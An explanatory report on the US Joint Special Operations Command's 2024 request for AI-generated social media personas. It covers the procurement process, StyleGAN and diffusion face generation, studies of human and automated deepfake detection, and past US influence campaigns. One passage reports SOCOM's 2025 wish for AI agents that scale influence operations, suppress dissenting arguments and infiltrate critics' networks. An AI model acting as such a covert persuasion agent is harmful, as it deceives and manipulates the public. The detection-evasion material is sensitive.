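# The 2024 US Special Operations Request for AI-Generated Online Personas

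## What kind of document was the wish list, and what became of the request?

In 2024 the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which runs the US military's most secret missions, told technology companies it was interested in software that could create fake people with faces, video footage and backgrounds who would pass as ordinary social media users. The request became news on 17 October 2024, when The Intercept published *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users*. Sam Biddle's article drew on a 76-page catalog of technologies that JSOC wanted, and quoted one entry at length. The entry begins with the statement that special operations forces "are interested in technologies that can generate convincing online personas." The personas were supposed to be undetectable to both human viewers and the software social media companies use to find fakes. Biddle called the catalog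 a "procurement document" and a "wish list," and quoted no comment on it from the military.

An online persona is a social media identity, with pictures and a history, for an invented person whom its makers present as real. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with machine learning to pass as genuine. Biddle explained that the software usually learns to recreate human features by analyzing a massive database of faces and bodies. A persona doesn't require a deepfake, since its makers can use a stolen photograph, and some deepfakes show real people, such as politicians. JSOC wanted to use deepfakes to create personas.

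The Intercept's article refers variously to the Pentagon, US Special Operations Command (SOCOM, or USSOCOM in official papers) and JSOC. JSOC is a component command of SOCOM, which is part of the Pentagon. SOCOM dates from 1987 and oversees and equips the special operations forces of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. JSOC usually describes itself as conducting studies, training, research and procurement so that different forces can work together. *Take a look at the Delta Force and SEAL Team 6 wishlist*, a 2019 article on the special operations website SOFREP, describes JSOC more plainly as the national counterterrorism and emergency force, with units including Delta Force, SEAL Team 6 and the Intelligence Support Activity.

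### Which list it was

The Intercept's article does not give the catalog's official title, but it was probably USSOCOM's list of Technical Interest Items. The catalog's entry on fake people, item 651.1, *User-Generated Content Support (Imagery, Video, and Voice)*, is public, and its two pages are headed "Technical Interest Item." According to USSOCOM's *2024 Joint Capability and Technology Engagement (JCTE)* (2024), a notice to industry dated 22 October 2024, the command had published a comprehensive unclassified list of these items that September. The list was posted on Vulcan, a government website for scouting new technology.

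It is fairly safe to infer that this list and The Intercept's 76 pages are the same document, although neither the notice nor the article links them explicitly. Biddle called the catalog new in mid-October, a few weeks after the list's September release. Item 651.1 also falls within the notice's range of item numbers, 611.0 to 763.1, which use the same format. The item's heading adds slight support, because it uses the 2024 wording rather than the previous year's title, "Technology Interest Items."

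A label at the top of the entry marks the item as new, but in the searchable text of the public copy it reads "New for 202" without the last digit, so the label alone doesn't show which year the item was added. If the missing digit were a 3, JSOC would have carried the item over from an earlier list, and the request would be older than the press coverage suggested.

JSOC had by then been issuing such lists for about ten years. In January 2015, it announced a secret list of roughly 100 "technology and capability needs" and mentioned an edition from the year before (JSOC 2015). In spring 2016, it offered a secret list of about 100 needs and an unclassified subset of about 40 (JSOC 2016). Most of the categories were typical of special operations, such as breaching, communications, electronic warfare, and lightening the soldier's load. By March 2019, when Shephard Media's *JSOC identifies areas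 of Interest* (2019) covered that year's list, the "needs" had been renamed "interest items," a term that implies less commitment. The 2019 categories also included Advanced Analytics, which contains item 651.1. SOFREP was already calling the lists "wishlists."

### From an interest item to a contract

JSOC explained the purpose of these lists most fully in the notices that came with them. In its *2023 Technology Interest Items List*, dated 3 July 2023, the command said it wanted "to inform and influence industry's internal investment decisions." The reasoning is that formal requirements, contracting and acquisition take a long time, and special operations forces may lose a technical edge while they wait. A company that knows early what the forces want may start building it with its own money. It keeps its intellectual property and can also sell the product to civilian customers, which may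 make it cheaper for the government.

In the same notice, JSOC told companies that this was not a solicitation for proposals or a broad agency announcement, which is a formal, open invitation to propose research that an agency may pay for. It did not expect to award contracts "as an immediate result." In 2015 and 2016, JSOC had told companies that it expected no contracts as a result of its notices. The word "immediate" appears in JSOC's *2021 Joint Capability and Technology Engagement (JCTE) Interest Items List* (2021) and again in 2023. One added word is weak evidence, but it does leave open the possibility of a later contract.

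JSOC first releases the two versions of the list. Anyone with access to Vulcan can download the unclassified one, while companies must ask by email for the secret one. Some weeks or months later, a second notice invites companies to submit proposals through Vulcan, which specialists then review. JSOC's *2021 Joint Capability and Technology Engagement (JCTE) Event* (2021) describes this stage in the most detail. A small team judged each proposal for technical merit and usefulness in operations, then passed the suitable ones to the people who had written the interest items, who could ask for a briefing or a demonstration. If they were not interested, the company received a written assessment with the reasons. Each interest item therefore came from someone inside the command who was ready to look at answers. The lead organization for item 651.1 is listed only as "INTEL."

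A proposal that survives review leads to a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, a legal form that dates from a 1986 law on moving technology from government laboratories into commercial use. A CRADA is not a purchase. In 2015 JSOC said it would contribute a technical contact, copies of test results, a written assessment with frank anonymous comments from its own people, sponsorship at a SOCOM event where companies demonstrate equipment, and help in moving the product into use, but it did not list payment. USSOCOM's *2023 Joint Capability and Technology Engagement (JCTE) and Joint Innovation Medical Symposium* (2023) made the separation between CRADAs and funding explicit. It restricted the general event to CRADA proposals but let companies at a parallel medical event ask for government funding too. In 2015 JSOC expected between 5 and 25 agreements from a list of about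 100 needs, so most items would not have led to one.

Funding comes through other channels. In slides for a 2025 industry conference, Lisa Sanders, SOCOM's director of science and technology, put CRADAs under the heading of sharing technology and listed the sources of funding separately. One source is a five-year broad agency announcement, which SOCOM keeps open and updates from time to time with new areas of interest. Another is a small-business program that offers $175,000 for a first study and $1.3 million for a prototype. Engage SOF, the SOCOM team that handles ideas submitted through Vulcan, says they may go on to an experimentation event, a CRADA, a broad agency announcement or another kind of agreement. The team leaves that choice to whichever directorate or unit has the need, the interest and the budget.

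A contract binds a company to deliver something and the government to pay for it. Item 651.1 could have led to a contract for fake people only if there were a company with a credible product, a unit willing to spend its budget on it, and a funding channel. In an earlier document on deepfakes, USSOCOM came one step closer to a purchase by asking companies for white papers (short written pitches), which it did not do in item 651.1.

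"Wish list" is therefore a more accurate description than "procurement document," because the list includes no budget, no deadline for bids and no promise to buy. A reader could still easily mistake it for an order, since JSOC announced its lists on the website where federal agencies advertise contracts, and item 651.1 uses the vocabulary of military requirements, with minimum and hoped-for levels of performance, quantities and delivery times. Biddle's opening statement that the command "is looking for companies to help create" the fake users is accurate if "looking" is read broadly, but the list doesn't show that the Pentagon was about to buy them. It is strong evidence of what someone in JSOC wanted but almost no evidence of what JSOC already had, since a unit may ask for a better version of a tool it owns as readily as for a new one.

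### After the report

USSOCOM published the second notice for the 2024 list on 22 October, five days after The Intercept's report. In the notice, it invited CRADA proposals by 15 November, but only on 17 numbered items, which did not include item 651.1. It also posted an extract of the list containing only those 17 items.

Items outside the selection stayed on the command's comprehensive September list. In the same paragraph of the notice, the command described that list as still "a valid and valuable reference in general" and said that it was focusing on the 17 items "for this event." The notice therefore does not support the conclusion that the command dropped the request as an embarrassment. A company with a face generator to offer could still approach SOCOM through Vulcan or answer a broad agency announcement, but it could not use this event.

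Item 651.1 was also one of many items that the invitation left out. It fills two pages of the 76-page list. If entries generally take one or two pages, the list holds somewhere between 35 and 75 of them, and the invitation omitted at least half. Most of those had attracted no press attention. The invitation included no items between 619.1 and 701.1, and 11 of its 17 item numbers are 750 or higher. JSOC does not explain its numbering in the notices, but if it numbers items in order of arrival, the selection favored recent ones.

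The article could still have caused the omission, since five days is enough time to strike a line from a notice. But the command gave no reasons for its choices, and no draft from before 17 October is public to compare with the final selection. Singling out items was not new either, as JSOC had marked some as priorities in the table of contents in 2021 and told companies to pay them particular attention. An ordinary choice of priorities explains the omission at least as well as embarrassment does, and the order of events doesn't show which was the cause.

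The public record of the request ends there. On 30 May 2025 JSOC approached industry again with *SOF Modernization Industry Engagement (SMIE)* (2025), but this time it offered only classified "problem statements" and no unclassified list. Companies had six days to request them and needed an address on one of the government's secure email networks. Selected companies would present their proposals in person in the Washington area in July. The range of possible outcomes was wider than in 2024 and included "a funded contract" alongside a CRADA, a demonstration or a loan of equipment. The request for fake internet users could have been in the classified statements, with a better chance of funding than in 2024, or JSOC could have dropped it.

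No unclassified list for 2025 or 2026 has come to light, and neither has any report of an award for item 651.1. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no award was made. A contract could be listed in federal spending records under a title that mentions neither personas nor the item number, and journalists may not have noticed it. A CRADA would be even harder to find because it involves no payment to look up. JSOC also told companies in 2015 that both parties can keep the research results confidential for up to five years, even from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. For an agreement that began in early 2025, that period could last until 2030.

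Other parts of the Defense Department remained interested in related technology. Biddle (2025), in *Pentagon Document*, reported on American plans for AI-generated propaganda overseas. A year later Peck (2026), in *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones*, described a solicitation under the department's small-business research program for simulated people who would make an enemy's AI think decoy phones had real users. That request had reached a funding program, which item 651.1 is not known to have done. But it was for decoy phones rather than social media accounts, and it does not indicate that anyone had bought what JSOC described in 2024.

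## What did the entry ask for, and could the technology deliver it?

JSOC's two-page entry on fake people, *User-Generated Content Support (Imagery, Video, and Voice)*, is mostly a table of four requirements. Each has a threshold, the minimum JSOC would accept, and an objective, the performance it hoped for. Companies would deliver faces in "packages," each containing pictures of one invented person.

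| Requirement | Threshold | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Face images, 2D and 3D | Five packages that withstand scrutiny by machines and social media platforms; further photos within 72 hours | Ten packages that withstand both machine and human scrutiny; further photos on demand; five more packages "on the shelf" for use within 72 hours |
| "Selfie" video of the same faces | Five video packages with a 360-degree selfie capability that withstand machine and platform scrutiny | Ten video packages that withstand both machine and human scrutiny; five more face-image packages on the shelf |
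| Backgrounds | Environments and landscapes in 360 degrees | Artificial environments, plus re-creations of real landscapes, in 360 degrees |
| Sound | Audio layers specific to the 3D or 360-degree video | The same, available within 72 hours |

The face images had the longest specification. The customer would choose characteristics such as ethnicity, age and gender, and the company would supply a face that belonged to no real person. Each package had to show that face from all angles, with several expressions, in color and black and white, and in light ranging from sunlight to candlelight. On request, it would also include photos good enough for government identification. The videos had to look as if the invented person had shot them. The customer could name a real location for the background, and the company had to make faces and landscapes that matched in one image.

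JSOC asked for location-specific audio, "including ambient environment audio," which means the background noise of the place in the video. Although the entry's title includes the word "Voice," JSOC did not ask for speech. A voice could count as an audio layer, but JSOC set no standard for speech, accent or language.

JSOC asked for small quantities, five people or ten with a handful in reserve, and did not specify whether it meant per order, per year or in total.

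The entry also set two standards of realism, a difference that summaries tend to miss. In its descriptions of the face images and selfie videos, JSOC required them to withstand both machine and human scrutiny. The threshold column required only that they withstand machine and platform scrutiny, with human scrutiny listed as an objective. The Intercept's opening description of fake users "so convincing that neither humans nor computers will be able to detect" them fairly reflects what JSOC hoped for but overstates the minimum. JSOC also never defined "withstand." It named no platform, detection software, acceptable failure rate or length of time, so a company could not have known for certain whether its product passed.

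### How StyleGAN makes a face

JSOC named one technology, StyleGAN, and allowed for "similar technology." Karras, Laine and Aila introduced StyleGAN at the chipmaker Nvidia in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates which images are generated and which are real photographs. Engineers use the discriminator's results to adjust both networks until it has difficulty telling the two apart, though other detection software may not have the same difficulty.

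Karras and colleagues left the discriminator alone and redesigned the generator. It starts every face from the same small grid, 4 by 4, and enlarges it in steps to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A separate eight-layer network converts 512 random numbers into another 512, from which the system computes a "style" for each of the generator's 18 layers. The style acts on the layer's feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where visual patterns occur. For a feature map *x* with mean μ(*x*) and standard deviation σ(*x*), the operation is

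AdaIN(*x*, *y*) = *y*ₛ · (*x* − μ(*x*)) / σ(*x*) + *y*ᵦ

where the style supplies the scale *y*ₛ and the shift *y*ᵦ. The subtraction and division erase whatever scale and shift the previous style imposed, so each style controls one layer until the next takes over.

Different layers of the system control features of different sizes. The styles at the coarsest resolutions, up to 8 by 8, set the pose, the shape of the face, the general hairstyle and any eyeglasses. Those at 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 set smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open. Those at the finest resolutions mainly set colors and small-scale texture. Random noise, which the system adds at every layer, determines details such as the position of individual hairs.

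In its original form, StyleGAN could generate any number of different faces, but it was a poor match for JSOC's request for one fixed face in many poses. The same coarse styles control both pose and face shape, so copying a pose from a second face tends to copy that face's shape too. Users of GANs also typically cannot choose the gender, ethnicity or background of the result, as Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*.

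StyleGAN was also well known by 2024. Nvidia had released it in 2019 and had since brought out StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3. The website This Person Does Not Exist offered StyleGAN faces to anyone, and they became common in deceptive campaigns, according to *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) by DFRLab, a research group that investigates online influence operations. Researchers and observant users then learned to recognize the typical errors in these faces. Within a year of StyleGAN's release, Facebook said it had removed a network of accounts that used them. Because a profile picture stays online while detection improves, a face that passes as real one year may be recognized as fake the next.

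Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for this kind of work. They are trained to remove noise from images, and they create a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it in steps, usually guided by a written description. The user can ask for a particular age, ethnicity, expression or setting. Keeping the same person from one picture to the next was harder, but consumer products now advertise it. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertised better preservation of the subjects in a user's reference photos. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) promised consistent characters across rounds of editing and put usage at 4 billion images a week. These are a vendor's descriptions of its own product, and they don't establish that the pictures would meet JSOC's standard. But making a set of pictures of the same person to specification, which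 was awkward with StyleGAN, is now close to an ordinary use of the technology.

### Human scrutiny

People were already bad at spotting single generated faces two years before JSOC's list. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) asked 315 people to tell real faces from generated ones, using a set of 400 of each. The generated faces came from StyleGAN2, and each participant saw 128 faces, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*. This first group was right 48.2% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. A second group of 219, who received training and feedback, reached 59.0%. A third group of 223 rated the generated faces 7.7% more trustworthy on average than the real ones.

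Later GAN faces were even harder to detect. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports how well people detected StyleGAN3 faces when given up to ten seconds per face. People with typical face-recognition ability identified only 30–31% of the fakes, and "super-recognizers," who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces, identified 41%. New groups given about five minutes of training on common flaws identified 51% and 64%, respectively, but the trained typical viewers still could not tell real faces from fake ones better than chance.

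Results for newer generators are mixed. Kramer and colleagues used ChatGPT to make fictional counterparts of 96 real portraits and showed a mixture to 110 people, whose overall accuracy was 43%. They estimated that viewers recognized about 20% of the generated faces as fake and about 62% of the real ones as real, which means viewers were nearly twice as likely to call a real photograph fake as a generated one. Some of the many people who see a persona will suspect its face is fake, but their suspicion does little to expose it if they suspect real people even more often. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) likewise reports accuracy of only 54% on portraits.

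The best counter-evidence comes from Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*. They tested 1,664 people on portraits that they had made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, and average accuracy was 85.2%. Accuracy fell with age, more steeply on phones than on computers. The study's design may have raised the score, because two-thirds of the 210 images were generated. Someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored around 67% if the images were drawn evenly from the set. Kramer and colleagues had also matched their generated pictures to the real photographs in color, contrast and sharpness, while participants in the Korean study often relied on texture and a painting-like look. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to, and suggest that a carefully prepared portrait can pass as real even though casually generated ones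 often look generated.

Two other studies found accuracy in between. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 young adults faces for 2.75 seconds each, half of them generated by the diffusion model Adobe Firefly, and found 65.5% accuracy. In a much larger experiment cited in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, 50,444 participants correctly identified 76% of synthetic photographs and 74% of authentic ones. Diffusion models gave users far more control than GANs, but at least some of them produced faces that were easier to spot. Ivory and colleagues also tested cloned voices and found just 54% accuracy, so speech might have been one of the easier things to supply if JSOC had wanted it.

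In all these experiments, the participants knew that some of the images were fake. People scrolling through a social network usually have no such warning, so the figures probably overstate how often they would notice. The figures may understate how often a suspicious person investigating one account would notice, because that person has more time and more than a single picture to examine.

The evidence on video is less settled. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people judged 20 clips each and were right 75.3% of the time. The clips ranged from wholly generated scenes to real footage with small alterations. Newer experiments use better generators, but they don't match JSOC's request closely. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) had 87 people judge 36 clips about film, history and the environment. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used 21 pairs of human-made and AI-generated videos on everyday topics, with Sora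 2 and Veo 3 among the generators. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) used five-second clips. All three test whether a single clip looks real, but a persona's selfie videos would also have to show the same person each time, in places that fit the story.

These experiments do not cover the other two requirements, 360-degree backgrounds and location sound. The sound seems the easiest of the four to provide, since a recording from the right place would do. The backgrounds are harder, because a viewer who can look around a scene has more chances to find something that does not fit. It is unclear whether any company could have met that requirement in 2024.

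### Machine scrutiny

JSOC required that the personas at least withstand machine scrutiny, which is odd if people are so easy to fool. It may have done so because a platform can remove an account, while a viewer who doubts it may just scroll past.

Detection software does very well in the laboratory. Researchers often measure its performance by AUC, the probability that a detector will rate a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing would score 50%, and a perfect detector would score 100%. The review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists one detector that scores around 99% on controlled datasets but only 80–81% on deepfakes collected outside the laboratory.

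The most relevant test is Deepfake-Eval-2024, a set of deepfakes that circulated on social media in the year of JSOC's list. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on it and that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. Halving a near-perfect AUC leaves about 50%, the same as random guessing. Further training on the new material helped somewhat. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) report accuracies of 61% to 69% for three retrained open-source models and 82% for the best commercial one. They raised a simple older method to 81% by tuning it more carefully, so some of the weakness lay in how researchers had set up the detectors.

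Other tests had similar results. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes from social media and concludes that those from universities and government are not ready for direct use. Several commercial tools did reasonably well on images and much worse on videos. *VendorBench-100* (2026) calls the research on whether laboratory accuracy carries over to real-world data "consistently discouraging."

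An accuracy of 82% is also too low for a platform to remove accounts based on detection alone. If 100 of 10,000 accounts are fake, a detector that catches 82% of the fakes and wrongly flags 18% of the real accounts will flag 82 fake accounts and 1,782 real ones. These error rates help anyone trying to meet JSOC's threshold, but they do not guarantee success, because one detected image among dozens could expose a persona.

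Platforms also have their own systems, which outsiders can rarely test. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) offers some field evidence from a network of at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that posted about the US-Canada trade war. Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, the accounts published 3,201 videos, which were played 22.1 million times. TikTok labeled only 4% of the videos built on real creators' footage as AI-generated, and all the accounts were still active on 11 November. But the operators had copied real influencers' faces, then added AI voices and redrawn the lips. The network shows how weak a platform's labeling can be, but it doesn't test whether an invented face would pass, because most of what viewers saw in those videos was genuine footage.

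Invented faces are also in use. The New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated influencers posting pro-Trump content in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*. That count has the opposite bias because it includes only accounts that somebody recognized as fake.

### A convincing picture and a convincing person

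Although JSOC wanted whole personas, all four of its requirements were for pictures, video and sound. It did not ask for names, life stories, written posts, friends or accounts with years of activity. Even if a company had met all four requirements, someone else would have had to add these.

How convincing a persona must be depends on who is looking at it. Nightingale and Farid recount that before the 2020 US election, a 17-year-old student invented a candidate for Congress with a face from This Person Does Not Exist, and Twitter verified the account. The Canadian network did not need believable people to attract an audience either. One account used the same clip of the same man in six videos, including one about Canada's economy collapsing and another about the country building a future beyond the United States. This carelessness also helped expose the network. Steel and the rest of the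 research team connected the accounts through their shared formats, captions and typing errors, which better faces would not have hidden.

Many government services ask applicants for a selfie video to prove that they are real people, and Biddle wrote in The Intercept that SOCOM might be interested in defeating such checks. The request for photos of identification quality fits that idea. But JSOC did not mention identity checks in the entry, and selfies are also common on social media.

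## What were the fake people for?

JSOC gave one purpose for its fake people in *User-Generated Content Support (Imagery, Video, and Voice)*. Special operations forces would use them to "gather information" from public online forums, which is intelligence collection. Biddle's October 2024 article discussed the request alongside earlier American propaganda campaigns, which suggests that the personas would instead post messages to influence what foreign audiences think or do. The entry's wording favors collection, but some of what JSOC requested makes little sense for an account that only reads.

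### Collection or influence

Several details of the request fit intelligence collection. JSOC named "INTEL" as the lead organization and did not describe a message, an audience or a way to tell whether the personas had persuaded anyone. It wanted five or ten people, each in great detail. The small number and the detail are better suited to accounts that have to survive close inspection than to a crowd of accounts repeating a slogan.

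This reading has a weakness, because people can read a public forum without showing a face. JSOC did not explain why it wanted faces, but a few reasons are plausible. Many sites show their full content only to people with accounts, and a platform may run an identity check on an account it suspects. People who run online groups often look at applicants' profiles before admitting them. Gathering information can also mean privately messaging strangers to ask for it, and they may want to know who is asking.

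The selfie videos fit this last use best. A video of the same invented person in a real place chosen by the customer would support a claim to live there, which someone who only reads posts would not need to make. JSOC therefore probably expected the personas to interact with people. That can still be a way to gather information, since intelligence officers often get it by talking to those who have it, but it is more active than the phrase "gather information" suggests.

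An influence campaign would explain the videos just as well, because a propagandist could use footage that appears to come from a local. The military calls such work Military Information Support Operations, or MISO, formerly psychological operations. *Military Information Support Operations (MISO)*, by Richards, a SOCOM program manager, defines it as planned operations that convey selected information to foreign audiences to influence their emotions, motives and reasoning, and ultimately the behavior of foreign governments, groups and individuals. JSOC did not mention MISO in item 651.1, so the evidence for influence comes mostly from what the US military had done before.

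### Earlier American personas

In 2011 the US military's Central Command (Centcom), which covers the Middle East and Central Asia, confirmed that it had awarded a $2.76 million contract for software to manage fake identities. The contract went to Ntrepid, a newly formed company registered in Los Angeles, according to Common Dreams (2011), which reprinted The Guardian's report. It called for up to 50 controllers in the United States and required each identity to have a convincing background and history, according to Privacy SOS, a civil liberties website. Each controller could run up to 10 identities, according to Boing Boing's *US military launches Operation Sock Puppet* (2011), so the maximum was 500. JSOC did not include such backgrounds and histories in item 651.1 thirteen years later.

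A Centcom spokesman, quoted in The Black Vault's *Operation Earnest Voice*, said the 2011 software supported classified blogging on foreign-language websites to counter extremist and enemy propaganda outside the United States. The software was part of a wider program, Operation Earnest Voice, which General James Mattis, then head of Centcom, told Congress supported "all activities associated with degrading the enemy narrative." It is unknown whether the software worked. Centcom would not tell The Guardian whether the project was running. Six weeks after the story broke, the programmer Aaron Swartz was still requesting the winning proposal and any documents about the software's use (*Persona Management Software*, 2011).

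Far more is known about a network that Twitter and Meta removed in July and August 2022. Both companies gave data to Graphika, a firm that analyzes social networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which together published *Unheard Voice* (2022). The report calls the network the most extensive case of covert pro-Western influence on social media that open-source researchers had studied. Meta's data covered 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. Twitter's covered 146 accounts and 299,566 tweets, though some of the accounts belonged to an openly American campaign.

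The covert accounts praised American aid and criticized Russia, China and Iran. Some posed as local people and others as independent news outlets. Their profile pictures included faces made with generative adversarial networks, a picture stolen from a dating website and an altered photograph of the Puerto Rican actor Valeria Menendez.

Graphika and Stanford did not name the operator. Three months later, Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) linked the network to "individuals associated with the US military," which is weaker than saying the military ran it. The Intercept has since described Centcom as the operator.

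The audience was small. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19% of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers, and the two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a connection to the US military. But two Facebook videos drew hundreds of thousands of views, one about Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols and the other a non-political video about an Uzbek farmer who grew fruit in the desert.

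Better faces would not have solved the network's other problems. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory found that accounts in three of the four regional groups posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, and Meta noticed that the network was busiest during American office hours. The news articles included word-for-word translations from English that did not sound like native Russian. The Iranian part of the network was small, though, with just 21 Twitter accounts and five Facebook profiles. Ten good personas would have been a plausible size for a small campaign in one country, so the quantities in item 651.1 are weaker evidence for collection than they first appear.

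In June 2024, four months before the wish list became news, Reuters revealed that the Defense Department had run a secret social media campaign against China's Covid vaccine. The campaign began in the Philippines in 2020 and ended in mid-2021. Reuters identified at least 300 Twitter accounts that matched former officials' descriptions. The posts called the Sinovac vaccine "fake," although the World Health Organization has described it as safe and effective. The Intercept, recounting these findings in 2025, attributed the campaign to a fear that the vaccine would draw Asian countries closer to China. Jonathan Braga, then the general in charge of special operations in the Pacific, had pressed Washington to back the campaign. It is unknown how many people, if any, the posts discouraged from getting vaccinated.

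The push came from Braga, a special operations commander, which makes it more plausible that the fake people were meant for influence operations. But Braga's command was not JSOC, and no intelligence office is known to have led any of these campaigns.

### Do such campaigns work, and does AI help?

Emerson Brooking, a fellow at DFRLab who once advised the Pentagon on cybersecurity, told The Intercept in 2025 that American efforts to suppress dissent and generate good press abroad "have not worked very well" and can be counterproductive when the American public learns of them. Brooking thinks AI "tends to make these campaigns stupider, not more effective."

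The 2022 figures support Brooking's view of the American record, but likes and retweets measure attention rather than belief, and researchers can only study detected campaigns. Undetected campaigns may have done better.

The evidence from 2026 on AI is more mixed than Brooking's remark suggests. Meta finds AI in virtually every influence network it disrupts, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Iran-linked network's Instagram meme accounts, compared with roughly 12,000 for the American network's Instagram accounts in 2022, but Meta still called the Iran-linked network's engagement "meaningful but limited." A Russia-linked operation used ChatGPT to invent a research institute, complete with papers and the names of real experts who had never agreed to appear. The institute looked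 credible, but its posts reached few people, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

Researchers' predictions of more sophisticated deception have not held up well either. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, in *Cheap Tricks*, describe campaigns that run on "AI slop," meaning cheap, mass-produced material. DiResta (2026), however, holds in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, while leaving open whether they move public opinion. A 2024 experiment in the journal PNAS Nexus suggests that the writing itself isn't the obstacle to persuasion, since text from language models was nearly as persuasive to Americans as real covert propaganda. But a fake account first has to find readers, which the experiment didn't test because participants were given the text.

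The best counterexamples to Brooking avoid that problem by not relying on a believable fake person. The analyst Max Lesser told RFE/RL that Iran's AI-generated Lego videos were probably among the most successful Iranian propaganda aimed at foreigners that Lesser had seen, and viewers would not mistake Lego figures for real people. In October, a Russia-linked fake video accused James Talarico, a US Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's false claims to their users, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. This gave the claims the credibility of a chatbot, which no social media persona could have supplied.

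A campaign may also succeed without changing anyone's mind. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) discusses a Clemson University study that tracked invented stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. If getting people to look up a story counts as success, Brooking's verdict may be too harsh.

None of this suggests that unconvincing faces held influence campaigns back. The American network lacked an audience, and more convincing faces would not have given it one. An account for gathering information doesn't need an audience. It has to avoid removal and win the trust of a few people, and a convincing face helps with both. This is a reason, though not a strong one, to think the personas were meant for gathering information rather than for influence, because military offices sometimes ask for things that would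 not solve their problem.

### Three other requests

SOCOM asked for influence technology in plain words. In October 2022, its science and technology directorate added a section on military information support operations (MISO) to a broad agency announcement first published in 2020, as The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* (2023) reported. There, SOCOM sought "a next generation of 'deep fake' or other similar technology" for messages and influence operations through "non-traditional channels," and listed "disinformation campaigns" among the uses. The announcement was open until the end of 2025.

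SOCOM went further in a 2025 document on technology it hoped to buy within five to seven years. It wanted AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human instruction, to "increase the scale of influence operations." According to The Intercept, the agents would collect posts, analyze the situation and reply with messages that served MISO objectives. They would also "suppress dissenting arguments" and gain access to the profiles and networks of people who tried to discredit those messages. SOCOM reasoned that online debate moves too fast for its personnel to keep up. It also wanted models of entire societies so that planners could test a campaign on them first. The document still included the deepfake request from 2022.

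The AI "personalities" for decoy phones, which the Defense Department sought in September 2026, had a different purpose. Phones constantly emit data such as their location and device number, which an enemy can use to work out who is where and when something unusual is about to happen. Peck reports that the department wanted a decoy weighing less than two pounds that would imitate the phone signals of at least two people, and later four or more. The signals had to follow realistic daily routines. These personas had no faces or opinions and were not meant to interact with people.

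| Request | Who asked | Purpose | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes for MISO, October 2022 | SOCOM's science and technology directorate | Influencing foreign audiences | Broad agency announcement, open to white papers |
| Item 651.1, 2024 | JSOC, with "INTEL" in the lead | Gathering information from public forums | List of interest items |
| AI agents for MISO, 2025 | SOCOM's acquisition, technology and logistics center | Influencing audiences and countering critics | List of technology wanted within five to seven years |
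| Decoy phones, September 2026 | Defense Department | Hiding real phone users from surveillance | Small-business research solicitation |

The comparison is evidence against item 651.1 having a hidden influence purpose. SOCOM had published the words "disinformation campaigns" in an unclassified document two years earlier, so JSOC had no obvious reason to disguise influence as intelligence collection. JSOC also had a suitable label for influence work and didn't use it.

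The 2022 request weakens that argument in one respect. In the same section, USSOCOM asked for a way to collect data from social media and local news so that MISO troops could "craft and direct influence operations." Information gathered from forums can be the first step in a propaganda campaign, and JSOC did not state how it would use what the personas learned. Most likely, an intelligence office wanted the personas mainly to collect information, including through conversations with real people. But the entry does not prohibit using them for influence, and a later user could have done so without changing the pictures.

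### The rules for each use

American law limits military propaganda mainly by its audience. Section 2241a of title 10 of the US Code bars the Defense Department from spending money on publicity or propaganda within the United States unless another law specifically authorizes it. The section does not prohibit deceiving foreigners. Congress affirmed in section 1631 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 that the secretary of defense may conduct clandestine operations in the information environment, and classed them as traditional military activities. They therefore generally do not count as covert action, which requires a presidential finding.

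A post written for a foreign audience can also reach Americans. To address this, the military said in 2011 that using its personas in English would be "unlawful" and that it was not targeting Facebook or Twitter, according to Privacy SOS. But it is hard to keep foreign and American audiences separate on a global platform, because users share and translate posts and millions of Americans read Arabic, Russian or Farsi.

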